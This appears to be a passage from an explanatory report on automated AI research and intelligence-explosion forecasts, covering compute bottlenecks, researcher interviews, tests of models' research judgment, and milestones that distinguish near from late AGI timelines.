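Even if no idea is missing, one slow step can hold up a whole project. If AI did nine tenths of a research project instantly, the last tenth would still take as long as before, so the project could never go more than ten times as fast. Tadepalli's formula has no such limit, because more labor can always make up for a shortage of chips. With the same chips, ten times the labor gives 3.5 times the progress, and 100 times the labor gives 12.6 times. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about which of these models is more accurate. Both are guesses, because nobody has observed a laboratory with 100 times its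 usual labor.

Computing power was the constraint researchers named most often in interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). It came up in 11 of the 25 interviews, while data came up in five. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, after 182 people were invited. Seven of those interviewed worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were at universities, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

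Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) took Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power. The supply of chips may matter more in a few years. The top laboratories' computing power has been growing faster than the world's total because they have been taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI argues that once they have most of it, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so it would take dramatic economic changes to speed up production much.

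METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, according to Lorica. Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge one of the report's most important conclusions. TasteVal suggests that researchers could also get more out of the same chips if AI chose the experiments.

Deciding what to work on is harder to automate. In 15 of the interviews, researchers distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be the harder part. Two of them located the difficulty in telling good ideas from bad ones, since models can produce any number of ideas. Three recent tests support them:

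- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while other researchers agreed with them about 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.
- Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers in the same fields went on to publish. The models got the broad directions right but were far behind on concrete approaches.
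- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly fail to choose better questions.

All of these tests treat human judgment as the standard, so a model with excellent but unfashionable ideas would score badly. This problem affects *IdeaTaste* most, because what people publish depends on funding and fashion as well as merit. But the results are consistent, and together they show that models are good at planning how to answer a question and noticeably worse at deciding which question to ask.

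LEAP's panelists also seem to expect obstacles beyond software, so that AI won't quickly master the rest of office work once it can do software work reliably. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in Wave 8, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Yet the experts' median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2050. Their forecast for the eight-hour tasks already looks slow, because at METR's recent doubling time, AI would reach eight hours only about five months after Mythos's result in May.

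### Laboratories and universities

Where people work also affects which argument persuades them. In the interviews, most researchers at the leading companies saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

A professor told Field and colleagues that skepticism is part of academic culture, and a student said that anyone in academia who raises an intelligence explosion risks being taken for a crackpot. Researchers with experience at AI labs said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. But AI companies also attract believers from universities and have investors to impress. Each side can therefore explain away the other's opinion without addressing its arguments.

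The interviews are better evidence of why people disagree than of how many do. Ten of the participants came through personal contacts or recommendations, and one person grouped the answers into themes. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured.

### Where the two sides' predictions differ

In 22 of the interviews, researchers discussed which milestones to watch for or what evidence would change their minds. Several milestones have now arrived or are close. A professor wanted to see 10,000 lines of correct code, and the compact proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude helped write has about 76,000 lines. A company researcher was waiting for a 40-hour time horizon. Public models have reached 27 hours, and at the recent pace they would reach 40 in about two months. A researcher at a nonprofit suggested a tenfold speed-up of AI researchers. Anthropic's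 staff report roughly that speed-up and Cotra calculated a similar figure, though nobody outside the company has measured it directly.

Those milestones are all about carrying out research. Others were about judgment, and there is little sign that AI has reached them yet. One researcher wanted models to get better at evaluating ideas in fields they had not been trained on. A student wanted an AI to propose a new way of training models after pretraining and show that it works on a large model.

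The arguments for near and late dates therefore give different predictions for the next year or two:

| Observation | If AGI is near | If ideas or bottlenecks hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rate of progress | Rises well above twice the old rate during 2027 | Stays near twice the old rate or falls |
| Progress at other companies | Speeds up in the same way | Shows little speed-up |
| Judging research proposals | Models soon agree with experts as often as other experts do | Models improve slowly, even as they run experiments better |
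| Working at one job for months | Models keep improving, through notes or new training | Models level off after the first weeks |

The rate of progress is the most informative of these, but a steady rate would be easy to misread. Improvements keep getting harder to find, so Anthropic needs increasing help from AI just to stay at twice its old pace. A steady rate in 2027 would mean that AI was contributing more every month, but only enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. The AI Futures Project's dates would then be too early, even though AI was doing most of the work.

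The supply of chips will provide another test. If the leading laboratories run out of computing power to take over from other companies, their supply of it will grow more slowly. People who think AI labor can replace experiments should expect progress to keep accelerating anyway, while those who think experiments are the bottleneck should expect it to slow within months.
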